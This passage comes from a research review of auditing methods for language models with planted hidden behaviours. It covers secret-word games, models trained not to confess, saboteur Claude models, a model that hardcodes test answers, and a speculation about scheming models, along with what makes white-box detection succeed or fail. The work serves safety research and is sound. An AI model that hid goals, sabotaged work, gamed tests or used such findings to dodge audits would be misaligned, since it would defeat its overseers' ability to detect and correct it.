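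The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32 and averaged each token's probability over the response. They discarded the tokens the model had written and took the most probable of the rest as a guess. The table shows the share of models for which each method found the word at least once in ten prompts.

| Method | Access | One guess per prompt | Five guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word directly | black-box | 0% | – |
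| Logit lens | white-box | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder | white-box | 35% | 55% |
| Starting the model's response with a phrase such as "My secret word is", after three turns of play | black-box | 70% | – |
| Another model guessing from the hints | black-box | 95% | – |

The 75% is less impressive than it looks, because five guesses on each of ten prompts can give an auditor up to 50 candidates. The logit lens's most frequent guess was the right word for only 20% to 25% of the models. The 95% result also shows that auditors don't need white-box access for this task, since the hints reveal the word. Cywiński and colleagues reply that reading the hints is unlikely to work on a model with a hidden objective. That is probably true, but they didn't test the white-box methods on such a model either.

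The same team then tested a wider set of secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). They trained Taboo models, models that act on the user's gender but deny knowing it, and models that follow encoded instructions without revealing them. White-box methods helped an auditor guess the secrets, but black-box attacks that write the start of the model's response worked better.

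For the Taboo and gender models, the researchers also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data, because they worried that training on a few hundred narrow examples would leave artificial biases in the activations and make white-box methods "unrealistically effective".

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on this suite. On Taboo, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the encoded instructions, it scored 59%, against 52%. The oracle needed only one question, while the earlier methods used pipelines hand-tuned for each task.

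In the first Taboo experiment, the logit lens found the word in 16.5% of single-guess attempts. The fall to 4% fits the worry about narrow data, but it is weak evidence because the auditing procedure also changed. In the later experiments, for example, a small language model read the tokens and made the guess.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracle on activation differences from six models they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or risky advice about extreme sports. Half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat. The oracle's descriptions earned an average grade of 2 out of 5, which means an investigator could identify the fine-tuning topic. Steering and Patchscope together earned the same grade, but only after being tuned for each model. Most of these models behaved normally outside their topic, so a higher grade may have been impossible.

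### AuditBench

These experiments used a few kinds of organism, each with its own training method. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to vary the behaviour and the training method systematically. It covers 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B using four training methods, producing 56 models.

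Half of the models learned the behaviour by transcript distillation, from 3,000 demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half learned it by synthetic document fine-tuning, from 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess. One method was supervised fine-tuning on responses with the confession edited out. The other was Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also learns from bad examples and so penalised the original confessions. KTO suppressed confessions more effectively. The researchers also checked whether the models had lost some ability to follow instructions, since that could bias an audit.

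The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most configurations it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the organism. Averaged over all tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then taught not to confess by supervised fine-tuning. For the same 14 behaviours, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models trained on transcripts and then with KTO.

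The models trained on documents confessed more readily even after the second round of training, so part of this gap has nothing to do with white-box methods. A better measure here is how much the white-box tools added to ordinary chat, which the table gives as an average for the five tools.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate with a white-box tool |
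|---|---|---|
| Documents | supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | supervised fine-tuning | less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

On two kinds of organism, the agent did worse with white-box tools than without them. A researcher who had tested only the first kind would have concluded that white-box access helps, and one who had tested only the last would have concluded that it distracts the auditor. Because the ranking differs between organisms, not all of them can be valid, even in the weak sense. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of organism, because nobody knows which kind best approximates future models.

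The averages also hide differences between tools. Activation oracles and one form of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Steering towards honesty made results worse, because the steered models reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them. None of the tools compared the organism's activations with a reference model's, so AuditBench doesn't test the model-diffing methods that Minder and colleagues used.

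On some behaviours, a white-box tool made a large difference. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the planted opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs on the easiest kind of organism. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped the agent identify another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. This may be because the tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which would rarely set off such a specific trigger.

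### What failure on an easy test shows

Even if planted behaviours are easier to find than unplanted ones, testing on them can still be worthwhile. A method that can't identify a crudely planted quirk in a model that doesn't hide it will probably miss subtler behaviour too. The testbeds could therefore rule out weak methods, even if passing them could never show that a method works on unplanted behaviour.

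Some invented numbers show how this works. Before any test, a researcher gives a method a 20% chance of being able to find unplanted behaviours. If it can, it will pass the organism test with probability 0.95. If it can't, it will still pass with probability 0.70, because the test is easy. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a method which passes works on unplanted behaviours is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.19 / 0.75 = 0.25

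and the chance for a method which fails is

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04

A pass raises the researcher's estimate from 20% to only 25%, while a failure cuts it to 4%.

With a hard organism, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose a method that works on unplanted behaviours has a 50% chance of passing, and one that doesn't has a 5% chance. A pass then raises the estimated probability that the method works on unplanted behaviours to 71%, while a failure lowers it only to 12%. So anyone who dismisses a method because it failed on an organism has to show that the organism was easy for that method.

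Detecting a planted behaviour can be hard even when researchers set out to build an easy test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to hide it. An auditor then had to distinguish the three saboteurs from two benign models. A human working with an automated agent classified all five correctly, while the agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The audit was black-box, but the same reasoning applies to white-box methods.

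In one respect, Treutlein and colleagues' easy test was harder than a real audit, because its benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. As a result, the scores of two saboteurs didn't stand out, and the agent missed them when working without a human, even though they sometimes stated their intention to sabotage. These misses don't show that the agent is useless alone. Treutlein and colleagues report that it would have succeeded without a human if the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

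White-box tests can be unexpectedly hard in similar ways. An AuditBench model trained not to confess is harder to audit than a model with a habit that nobody taught it to deny, such as OLMo's made-up cutoff dates. The failure of white-box tools on the KTO models therefore counts mainly against using them to audit models that conceal something.

An SAE trained on generic text is also unlikely to have a feature for the invented Oxford paper, whereas an ordinary bias such as flattery involves concepts that are common in such text. The SAE's failure to reveal the hidden motive is therefore only weak evidence that it would miss flattery.

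A planted fact may also be encoded too weakly to find. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then asked an oracle about each person using activations from a prompt that gave only the name. The oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models. The fine-tuned models themselves were over 80% accurate on open-ended questions but close to chance on yes-or-no versions. If their knowledge depends so much on the wording of the question, their activations may not hold the facts in a form that any method could read, so the oracle's low score may not reflect a weakness in the oracle.

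A test can also fail because of the investigator. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the test cases. The SAE produced features about competitive programming, a good clue, but investigator agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

Because researchers know which behaviour was planted, they can check the method's output for evidence that the investigator overlooked. If there is none, they can try other layers and prompts before they reject the method. But they can't tell from the organism alone whether an unplanted behaviour would have been easier or harder for the method to detect.

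## The case that narrow fine-tuning makes planted behaviours too easy to find

Stewart Slocum used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant false facts in models that he wanted to use as testbeds for auditing. The models mentioned the false facts in conversations that had little to do with them, which made the auditor's task too easy. Julian Minder and Clément Dumas then decoded the models' activations with the logit lens and found signs of the false facts before anyone had asked a relevant question. Cloud and Slocum describe these results in *Narrow Finetuning Is Different* and argue that narrow fine-tuning differs from the training of deployed models in ways that limit what researchers can conclude from narrowly fine-tuned models.

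### How narrow training differs

Narrow training leaves most of a model's behaviour unconstrained, because the loss depends only on the training data. If all of the data are about cake, the loss doesn't rise when the model's responses about law or medicine get worse. A diverse mixture would include some law and medicine, so the loss would rise if those responses got worse.

Training on a single subject may also make that subject too prominent in a model's internal representations, even in contexts where it is irrelevant, because training adjusts those representations to predict the data better. Cloud and Slocum raise this worry about the hidden-motive model that teams audited in Marks and colleagues' study, because that model learned about the biases of reward models from synthetic documents.

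They also suspect that behaviour learned from narrow data is fragile, meaning that it is less likely to persist when the context changes. A researcher who had worked on password-locked models, which do a task well only when the prompt contains a password, offered some support in a comment on the post. In a toy comparison, the behaviour was more fragile in a fine-tuned model than in one trained from scratch. But fragility could make an organism harder to audit, because the auditor's prompts might fail to trigger the quirk. The case that organisms are too easy to audit therefore depends mainly on salience.

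This argument holds only if narrow training leaves traces of its subject in the model's activations on unrelated text, ordinary training leaves no such traces of the behaviours it produces, and auditing methods succeed because of the traces. Slocum's experience is informal evidence that the traces exist, but it is not evidence about ordinary training or about why other methods succeed.

### Reading the topic from unrelated text

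In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues looked for such traces in 33 model organisms. They built some of these and borrowed the others, which were all based on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

| Kind of organism | Number | Training data | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact | one of five sets of false claims, e.g. that Roman concrete absorbs methane |
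| Emergent misalignment | 6 | bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports | to give such advice, and to misbehave on other subjects too |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | sequences of numbers | a preference for cats |
| Taboo | 6 | word-guessing games | to give hints about a secret word and keep the word hidden |

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, takes the average difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations at each of the first five tokens of unrelated text, then analyses these differences with Patchscope, the logit lens and steering. An auditor needs both models to use it, but not the fine-tuning data.

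Using the first five tokens makes this a demanding test, because the opening words of a random web page contain almost nothing related to cake. If the average difference on those tokens encodes cake, the fine-tuned model must be representing cake more or less regardless of the input.

Patchscope gave the clearest results. At the best position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of organism and the model. Far fewer tokens were relevant when the researchers applied Patchscope to each model's average activations instead of the difference between them. They also repeated the scoring with two other judge models. The three judges agreed only moderately about individual tokens, and the one used for the main results was the most lenient, but all three found many more relevant tokens in the differences than in the averages.

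To measure the effect of steering, the researchers converted texts into embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of them. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Steering the organisms with the average difference made their responses to prompts about lighthouses, birthday parties and urban beekeeping much more similar to the fine-tuning data. The researchers left out the cat organism because its data consist only of numbers.

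### A model that learned to love cats

The cat organism is Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on sequences of numbers from another model with a preference for cats. The fine-tuning gives it the same preference, an effect known as subliminal learning. The sequences never mention an animal, so an auditor who searched them for "cat" would find nothing.

Minder and colleagues computed the average difference between this model and the original on unrelated web text. Patchscope's top token was a formatting symbol, with a probability of 95.3%. The top ten also included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", each with a probability of about 1% or less. The organism would do badly under a score that adds up probabilities, like the one Szablewski and colleagues used for the lenses. But three words for cats in a list of ten give a reader a strong clue to the planted behaviour.

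Steering left little doubt about the planted preference. When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". An investigator that saw these tokens and compared the steered texts with unsteered ones concluded that the fine-tuning had produced a focus on cats and pets. It received the top grade of 5 and could identify the preference without sending the model any prompts of its own.

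The results for an organism trained on false baking advice were less complete. Its documents claimed, for example, that professional bakers set the oven to 450°F, use butter straight from the freezer and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. When asked for a joke, the steered model began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". The investigator concluded that the model had trained on technical baking instructions with a lot of scientific terminology, and earned a 3. This describes the documents well, but an auditor who read it would not learn that the advice was wrong.

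### How much an agent could work out

The researchers gave the same material to a GPT-5 agent for all 33 organisms. A competing GPT-5 agent saw only the unsteered responses. Both could send a limited number of prompts to the organism and the original model. The table shows the share of organisms for which each agent reached a given grade.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
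|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues summarise this as more than twice the success on the broad objective and over 30 times on specific details. The smaller ratio is more informative, because the larger one has so few successes in its denominator that it is unstable. The chat-only agent's 1% presumably counts single runs, since the researchers ran each agent five times and one organism out of 33 would be 3%. When they repeated the experiment once with a weaker version of GPT-5, the shares at grade 4 or higher were 60% and 6%, a ratio of ten.

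A grade of 2 is also easy to earn. In an example from the instructions for grading false facts, a model is trained on documents about why Mercedes became more productive, and the answer "business strategy" deserves a 2. So the 91% means the agent nearly always identified at least the rough topic. It found enough detail to earn a 4 for only 30% of organisms. For false facts, a 4 requires identifying roughly a quarter of the key claims in general terms or a tenth of them exactly.

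Results also varied by kind of organism. Using only activation differences, the agent reliably recognised harmful training data or odd behaviour in three of the six organisms with emergent misalignment. On Taboo, the chat-only agent did very well because the models' replies openly revealed that they had learned to play the game.

### Whether broad training leaves a similar trace

These results show that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces. To argue that these traces make the test unrealistic, Minder and colleagues also need to show that broader training doesn't leave them.

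In one experiment, the researchers used the pretrained model, before any chat training, as the reference model. The activation difference then included the effects of all post-training as well as those of the false documents. In tests with five false facts and two models, the agent's grades did not change significantly, although the trace was somewhat weaker. A brief round of narrow training therefore still stood out from the effects of all the training that had turned the pretrained model into an assistant. The researchers conclude that narrow training leaves an artificially strong trace compared with the effects of realistic post-training.

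They then left out the narrow training and compared three chat models with their pretrained versions. Neither the tokens nor the steered texts differed clearly from the baselines, except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the judge marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including "under the condition" and "on this basis". The phrases may reflect the style of the chat data, but the researchers couldn't check this without the original training set.

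This comparison shows that broad training as a whole doesn't produce an obvious topic, but it can't show that a particular habit acquired during that training leaves no trace. Chat training has no single subject, so it has no equivalent of the word "cake". The judge had only a generic description of post-training and would have had no reason to mark tokens as relevant if they pointed to a specific unplanted quirk. Early versions of OLMo 2, for example, had a habit of making up cutoff dates. If one of the models in this comparison had the same habit, and its activation differences contained tokens such as "2021" and "knowledge", the judge might well have marked them as irrelevant.

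The researchers also tested a more informative intermediate case: three versions of a model that can interpret images, which other developers had adapted to biomedical images, photographs of food and satellite images. This was real domain adaptation, and the training samples were less alike than those used for the organisms. The trace almost disappeared from the tokens, but steering still revealed a little of it. An agent that saw only the activation-difference results clearly outperformed a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. When it could also send five prompts, it lost this advantage. It often mentioned the right answer at first, but then got sidetracked by asking the models to interpret images that it could only describe to them in words.

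The trace therefore seems to weaken gradually as the data become more varied. In the comments below Cloud and Slocum's post, one reader objected that every training technique except pretraining on web text is narrow, and that frontier models show the same problems of odd salience and fragility. The reply was that this is a matter of degree, because researchers' fine-tuning is even narrower than that of frontier developers. The results for the image models fit the reply. If the reply is right, an unplanted behaviour that comes from a narrow part of post-training might leave a readable trace, though probably a fainter one than a typical organism's.

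### Why the trace is there

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Because all the samples share a subject, the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time.

A simplified calculation shows why adding a constant to the activations lowers the training loss. Suppose that a model gives the token "cake" a probability of 0.001 in every context, and that the addition raises this to 0.01. Each time the next token is "cake", the loss falls by log 10 ≈ 2.3. Each time it is another token, the loss rises by only log(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.009, because the total probability of the other tokens falls only from 0.999 to 0.99.

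In the baking documents, let "cake" be one token in 50. The average change in loss per token is

−(0.02 × 2.3) + (0.98 × 0.009) = −0.037

so training favours the constant addition. In general web text, where "cake" might be one token in 100,000, the saving almost vanishes and the loss rises by about 0.009 per token. A model that trained on both kinds of text would do better to raise the probability only when the context concerned baking. A model that sees nothing but baking documents has no incentive to learn the distinction. (These figures are invented.)

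If this explanation is right, removing the addition should make the organism worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting other text. The researchers tested this in three models with false facts. They ran the organism and the original model on the same text, and replaced part of the organism's activation with the corresponding part of the original's:

h̃ = P h_reference + (I − P) h_organism, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

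The matrix P picks out the part of a vector that lies along the average difference δ̄, and I − P picks out the rest. In the toy example from the section on methods, the organism's activation was (2.1, −0.4, 1.3) and the reference model's was (2.0, −0.9, 1.3). If δ̄ pointed exactly along the second number, the replacement would give (2.1, −0.9, 1.3), which restores the second number to the reference model's value and leaves the others unchanged. The researchers did this at every token position in the middle layer and measured the change in loss.

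Loss on the fine-tuning data rose clearly in all three models. To check that this wasn't just the effect of interfering with the activations, they repeated the procedure with 64 other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat data. These replacements had effects close to zero in most cases.

Without the trace, the Qwen and Llama models predicted unrelated pretraining text better. Gemma 3 1B predicted it slightly worse, by about as much as when the random directions were used instead. The researchers think fine-tuning changed Gemma's activations so much that restoring the original values along any direction does some harm.

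The results on unrelated text matter more for their explanation. Anything useful a model learned from the baking documents would help it predict them, so loss on those documents would rise even without overfitting. The fall in loss on other text is the evidence that the model brings in the subject where it doesn't belong, and it occurred in only two of the three models.

Other experiments by the same team are mostly consistent with overfitting. The trace weakened sharply when they mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. They had trained most of the organisms with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of additional weights. The trace became slightly stronger when they trained all the weights instead, so it was not a side effect of LoRA.

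They also tried to prevent the trace by removing these directions from the activations throughout training. This helped only modestly, and it lowered the agent's success in only one of three models. Presumably the model can encode the subject in other directions when it can't use these, so the trace doesn't depend on a single vector.

The explanation fits the cat organism less well. Its samples share a format, but they aren't visibly about cats, and a constant representation of cats doesn't obviously make a number more likely. The numbers must carry some signal of the other model's preference that the training picks up. Overfitting to a shared property of the samples could still be the cause, but that property doesn't have to be a topic that a human reader would notice.

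### Finding training content in output probabilities

Narrow training can also show up without any access to activations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text y of T tokens it is

PPL(y) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. An auditor can compute the perplexity of many completions under both the organism and a reference model, then rank the completions by the difference.

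In 2026, researchers found that they could identify what many publicly available organisms were trained on by ranking completions by how much lower their perplexity was under the organism than under a reference model. Suppose a completion about frosting has a perplexity of 20 under the reference model and 5 under the organism, while a completion about a holiday has perplexities of 10 and 9. The gaps are 15 and 1, so the frosting completion ranks first.

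An auditor can compute perplexity from the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, without looking at its activations. When comparing perplexities is enough to expose the training content, a white-box method that identifies the same content has not shown that access to the model's internals was necessary. This makes narrowly fine-tuned organisms weaker tests of white-box methods. A perplexity ranking would therefore be a sensible baseline for any method that uses a reference model.

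### What success on such a test can mean

When a method reports "cake" for the baking organism, it may have detected either the model's false beliefs or its recent training on a lot of text about cake. The Activation Difference Lens shows that detecting this training is enough to identify the topic, and often to earn a passing grade.

One could train a second organism on the same number of documents with accurate baking advice to test whether a method has found the false beliefs or only the subject of the training. If the method's output is the same for both organisms, it has found only the subject. The agent's description of the baking organism emphasised technical instructions and might have fitted the second organism just as well. The emergent misalignment organisms can produce more specific evidence. The agent described a model trained on risky financial advice as strongly biased towards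 risky, high-return strategies, and it would have had less reason to do so if the advice had been cautious.

A method that examines only the organism may get much less help from the trace left by narrow fine-tuning than one that compares the organism with a reference model. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, Patchscope found many relevant tokens in the difference between two models but few in the organism's activations alone. An exception was a version of Gemma 3 1B with all of its weights fine-tuned, where the trace was strong enough to read without a reference model. The white-box tools in AuditBench used no reference model, and on two of the four kinds of organism the agent did worse with them than with ordinary chat. If narrow training made every organism easy for every method, these tools should have done better.

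This uneven help could make the organisms invalid even in the weak sense. On narrow organisms, a diffing method that relies on the trace might outperform one that responds to the quirk itself, but the same method might do worse than the other on unplanted behaviours with a fainter trace.

For some audits, though, a strong trace is realistic. Cloud and Slocum point out that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on their own narrow data and deploy the results. Someone auditing such a model with access to the original faces much the same task as the agent did with the baking organism, and detecting the subject of the training would be useful in itself.

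They also suggest that some properties of narrow training might recur in future misaligned models. A model that schemes, pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate, might represent its scheming even in unrelated contexts. This is speculation, but it gives researchers a reason to keep some organisms with very salient behaviour while they try to make others more realistic.

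## Whether the training method matters when the behaviour is equally strong

An organism can be easy to audit because of how it was trained or because it shows its quirk strongly. If one organism mentions submarines in 90% of its military conversations and another does so in 30%, the first will probably be easier to audit, whatever training produced it. AuditBench planted each of its behaviours in four ways but did not explicitly match how often the resulting models showed them. To separate the two explanations, Szablewski and colleagues planted the same quirk in small models in several ways and tuned each run until the quirk appeared about equally often.

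### Three quirks, seven recipes and two models

The quirks are harmless and of three kinds: a false belief, a preference and a fixation. The cake organisms learn eight false facts about baking. Besides those about the oven temperature and the vanilla extract, they include claims that bakers should add boiling water in the final mixing stage and move the cake straight from the oven to the freezer. The Italian food organisms favour Italian dishes when they recommend or compare food. To count as the reaction, a response has to make the Italian option a central recommendation or present it as better than the alternatives, so a passing mention of pasta isn't enough. The submarine organisms bring up submarines when the subject is military.

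For each quirk, the researchers trained seven variants of each base model. One variant uses integrated DPO. The other six use post-hoc DPO, TD or SDF, with each method applied once to quirk data alone and once to quirk data plus an equal amount of unrelated data. The variants trained on quirk data alone allow the cleanest comparison between training objectives.

In the integrated runs, about 9,000 of OLMo's roughly 378,000 preference pairs (about 2.4%) contain false cake facts. The figures are 4,500 pairs (about 1.2%) for Italian food and 7,000 pairs (1.81%) for submarines. An integrated run takes about four hours on four H100 processors, while a post-hoc run takes about half an hour on a single A100, an older processor.

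The second base model, Gemma 3 1B, has no public post-training data to edit, so Szablewski and colleagues gave the finished model an extra DPO stage on OLMo's preference data. The integrated organisms learned the quirk during this stage, and the post-hoc organisms learned it afterwards. Integrated training on Gemma is therefore broad, but it doesn't repeat any of the model's original training.

Seven variants of each of three quirks on two base models make 42 organisms. The researchers also trained all seven OLMo cake variants twice more with the data in a different order, and retrained five submarine variants on data from another source, for a total of 61.

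### Making the quirk equally strong

The researchers measured each organism's quirk expression rate on a set of trigger prompts, using a language model to judge which responses showed the reaction. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the rate was close to the integrated DPO variant's. They measured the rate again on separate test prompts, because a match on the prompts used for tuning could be partly luck.

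On OLMo, the average rates were about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. Every variant was within 6 percentage points of the integrated one, except the two OLMo cake variants trained with SDF, which had slightly lower rates.

A six-point gap matters more at a rate of 12%, where it is half the rate, than at 77%. The Italian food variants seem to have been matched much more closely than that. In the first version of the paper, which used different test prompts, the seven OLMo variants ranged from 14.2% to 16.4%. OLMo without the quirk had a rate of 3.8% on those prompts, so even the trained organisms show only a mild preference.

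The judge was also less reliable on this quirk. It agreed with the labels on a calibration set 99% of the time for cake and submarines but 89% for Italian food, where it is harder to say what counts as a preference. Its mistakes on Italian food were therefore about as common as the quirk. Mistakes that affect all variants alike don't disturb the match, though, so this matters less for the comparison than it might seem.

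An organism that talks about submarines in every conversation would be easy to interpret regardless of how it was trained, so the researchers also measured how often the reaction appeared on general prompts. The rate averaged 0.14% across all trained variants, with a maximum of 1.0%, compared with 0.02% for models without a quirk.

The main results exclude the two OLMo submarine organisms trained with SDF because an investigator had some success guessing their quirk from ordinary responses to unrelated prompts. For consistency, the researchers also excluded the Gemma counterparts. This leaves five variants of the submarine quirk, so SDF can be compared with the other objectives only on the two food-related quirks.

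### Differences between training objectives

Organisms with equally strong behaviour can give very different logit lens results. The three OLMo organisms with the submarine quirk all mention submarines in 75% to 81% of their responses to military prompts. But at the last layer, the tokens that the judge connected with the quirk had a mean cumulative probability of only 0.034 for integrated DPO. It was 0.208 for post-hoc DPO and 0.687 for post-hoc TD, which were both trained on quirk data alone.

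These probabilities describe the direction of the average activation difference, not how likely the organism is to write about submarines, which it almost never does on general prompts. A small shift toward submarines alone therefore scores higher than a larger shift that combines submarines with many other changes.

Each difference also includes the effects of a full DPO stage, because the reference model is the checkpoint from before that stage. About twenty to seventy updates on submarine data were enough to make the quirk stand out from those effects in the post-hoc organisms. It stood out much less in the integrated organism, which learned it during the DPO stage.

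The standard errors are small (0.002, 0.013 and 0.060), but they reflect variation between token positions within one organism. They don't measure how much the scores would change if the researchers retrained each organism.

The ratio of 0.687 to 0.034 is about 20. In the first version of the paper, Szablewski and colleagues compared the most and least readable variants of each quirk for activation oracles, steering and the logit lens, leaving out scores below the noise floor. The ratios ranged from 1.2 to 20.4, so the submarine case appears to be the most extreme. In other cases, the training method made little difference.

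Each quirk was easiest to read after a different kind of training, so a benchmark builder can't solve the problem just by avoiding TD. The table gives each OLMo organism's best logit-lens score across the three layers. The post-hoc organisms shown were trained on quirk data alone.

| Quirk | Integrated DPO | Post-hoc DPO | Post-hoc TD | Post-hoc SDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 0.0020 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
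| Italian food | 0.024 | 0.0088 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Submarines | 0.034 | 0.208 | 0.687 | excluded |

SDF gave the highest score for cake and the lowest for Italian food, while TD gave the highest for submarines and the lowest for cake. Many of the smallest scores are probably indistinguishable from noise, so their order means little, but the highest score in each row is at least ten times the lowest.

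Differences in how the training data was built may explain part of this pattern. In the cake pairs, the chosen and rejected responses differ only in one fact. Both are about baking, so DPO should do little to make baking more prominent in the model. SDF raises the probability of every token in documents about cake, including ordinary baking words, which the judge can mark as relevant.

When a model organism is trained to mention submarines, TD trains it on entire responses about war, while DPO trains it mainly on the added mention of submarines. If the judge counts military words as relevant, the TD organism will score higher even if both organisms represent submarines equally strongly.

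For Italian food, the chosen and rejected responses in a pair differ in meaning only by the Italian dish, so DPO trains the model directly on the preference. The TD organism learns from the same chosen responses, but many of their words concern food in general, which the judge may not count as a sign of an Italian bias. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the numbers, and reading the lists of tokens would be a simple way to test it.

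The comparison between DPO and TD also depends on which layer the auditor examines. One layer earlier, the order is reversed for the submarine organisms, with 0.101 for post-hoc DPO and 0.003 for TD. TD therefore does not always make quirks easier to read than DPO does, since the order varies by quirk and, for submarines, by layer.

With activation oracles and steering, the ranking of training objectives also varied by quirk. Szablewski and colleagues describe the differences between Italian food variants as very large for the oracles. Across methods, they found the ranking largely inconsistent between quirks. In particular, post-hoc DPO is not reliably harder or easier to detect than the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning.

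### Where integrated DPO is hardest to read

The integrated DPO variant ranked more consistently. With activation oracles and steering, it had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk. The first version of the paper reported the same result on Gemma, where the researchers had tested two of the quirks by then. The revised version concludes more cautiously that integrated training often makes organisms harder to read.

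A rough calculation shows how surprising this would be if the training method made no difference. With a random order, the integrated variant would be among the bottom two of seven for cake, the bottom two of seven for Italian food and the bottom two of five for submarines with a probability of

2/7 × 2/7 × 2/5 = 0.033

So for a single method on OLMo, the pattern would arise by chance about one time in 30. Finding it with a second method makes chance a less likely explanation, but not 30 times less likely, because both methods use activation differences between the same models. The evidence is good for three quirks, but not overwhelming.

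The logit lens results agree for submarines, where the integrated organism has the lowest last-layer score of the five variants. For Italian food, however, it has the highest score of the seven variants, at 0.024, followed by post-hoc DPO with unrelated data at 0.019.

This counterexample depends on a score of 0.024 from layer 7, in the middle of the model, and Szablewski and colleagues describe the results at that layer inconsistently. They write in an appendix that every logit-lens score there is at or below the noise floor, except for a weak signal from the submarine organisms. But in their results table, the submarine organisms score below 0.0005 at layer 7, and the Italian food organisms trained with DPO score by far the highest.

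Either the text names the wrong quirk, or the noise floor for Italian food is higher than 0.024 and the counterexample is noise. A floor that high would be surprising. All three Italian food organisms trained with DPO score above 0.008 at this layer, while none of the four trained with TD or SDF exceeds 0.0013, and random noise would rarely separate the two groups this clearly. The cake organisms' output also helps set the floor, and at layer 7 it contains almost nothing related to cake, so it probably contains few food words of any kind.

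The conclusion only partly depends on resolving this. Without layer 7, the integrated organism's best score is 0.0027, at layer 14. This is well below the 0.019 for post-hoc DPO with unrelated data, but above the other five variants' scores. So the integrated organism is no longer the easiest to read with the logit lens, but it still isn't the hardest, if a score this small is above the floor at all.

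This one exception matters for whether organisms are valid even in the weak sense. For Italian food, moving from post-hoc to integrated training seems to help the logit lens and disadvantage oracles and steering. A benchmark of only post-hoc organisms could therefore favour a different method from a benchmark of integrated ones. We can't tell from Szablewski and colleagues' scores whether this happens, because only the logit-lens scores are unblinded.

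### Training again in a different order, and on a different model

Because the training data is shuffled randomly, two runs of the same recipe might differ as much as two runs of different recipes. To test this, the researchers trained each of the seven OLMo cake variants with three different orders of the data.

The three versions of a variant nearly always had similar scores. In the few exceptions, the scores still varied much less than they did across the seven training methods. This is evidence that shuffling alone doesn't explain the differences between methods.

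The cake results are weaker evidence than results for another quirk would have been, because the cake quirk is hard to read after almost any kind of training. On the logit lens, five of the seven variants score about 0.002 or less, and scores so close to zero have little room to vary. The cake results therefore don't rule out that a different order would lower the score of the submarine organism that scored 0.687 to, say, 0.4. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they lacked the resources to repeat the test for every quirk.

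The repeated runs also changed only the order of the data, keeping the same starting checkpoints and examples. When the researchers retrained the submarine variants on data from another source, the scores did change, even though the expression rate matched.

Changing the base model had a larger effect. The first version of the paper compares OLMo and Gemma in four cases. The training methods ranked similarly on both models for activation oracles on the submarine quirk and for steering on the Italian food quirk. The rankings differed substantially for activation oracles on the Italian food quirk and for steering on the submarine quirk. So an auditor who learns that one training method is hard for activation oracles on OLMo can't assume the same is true on Gemma.

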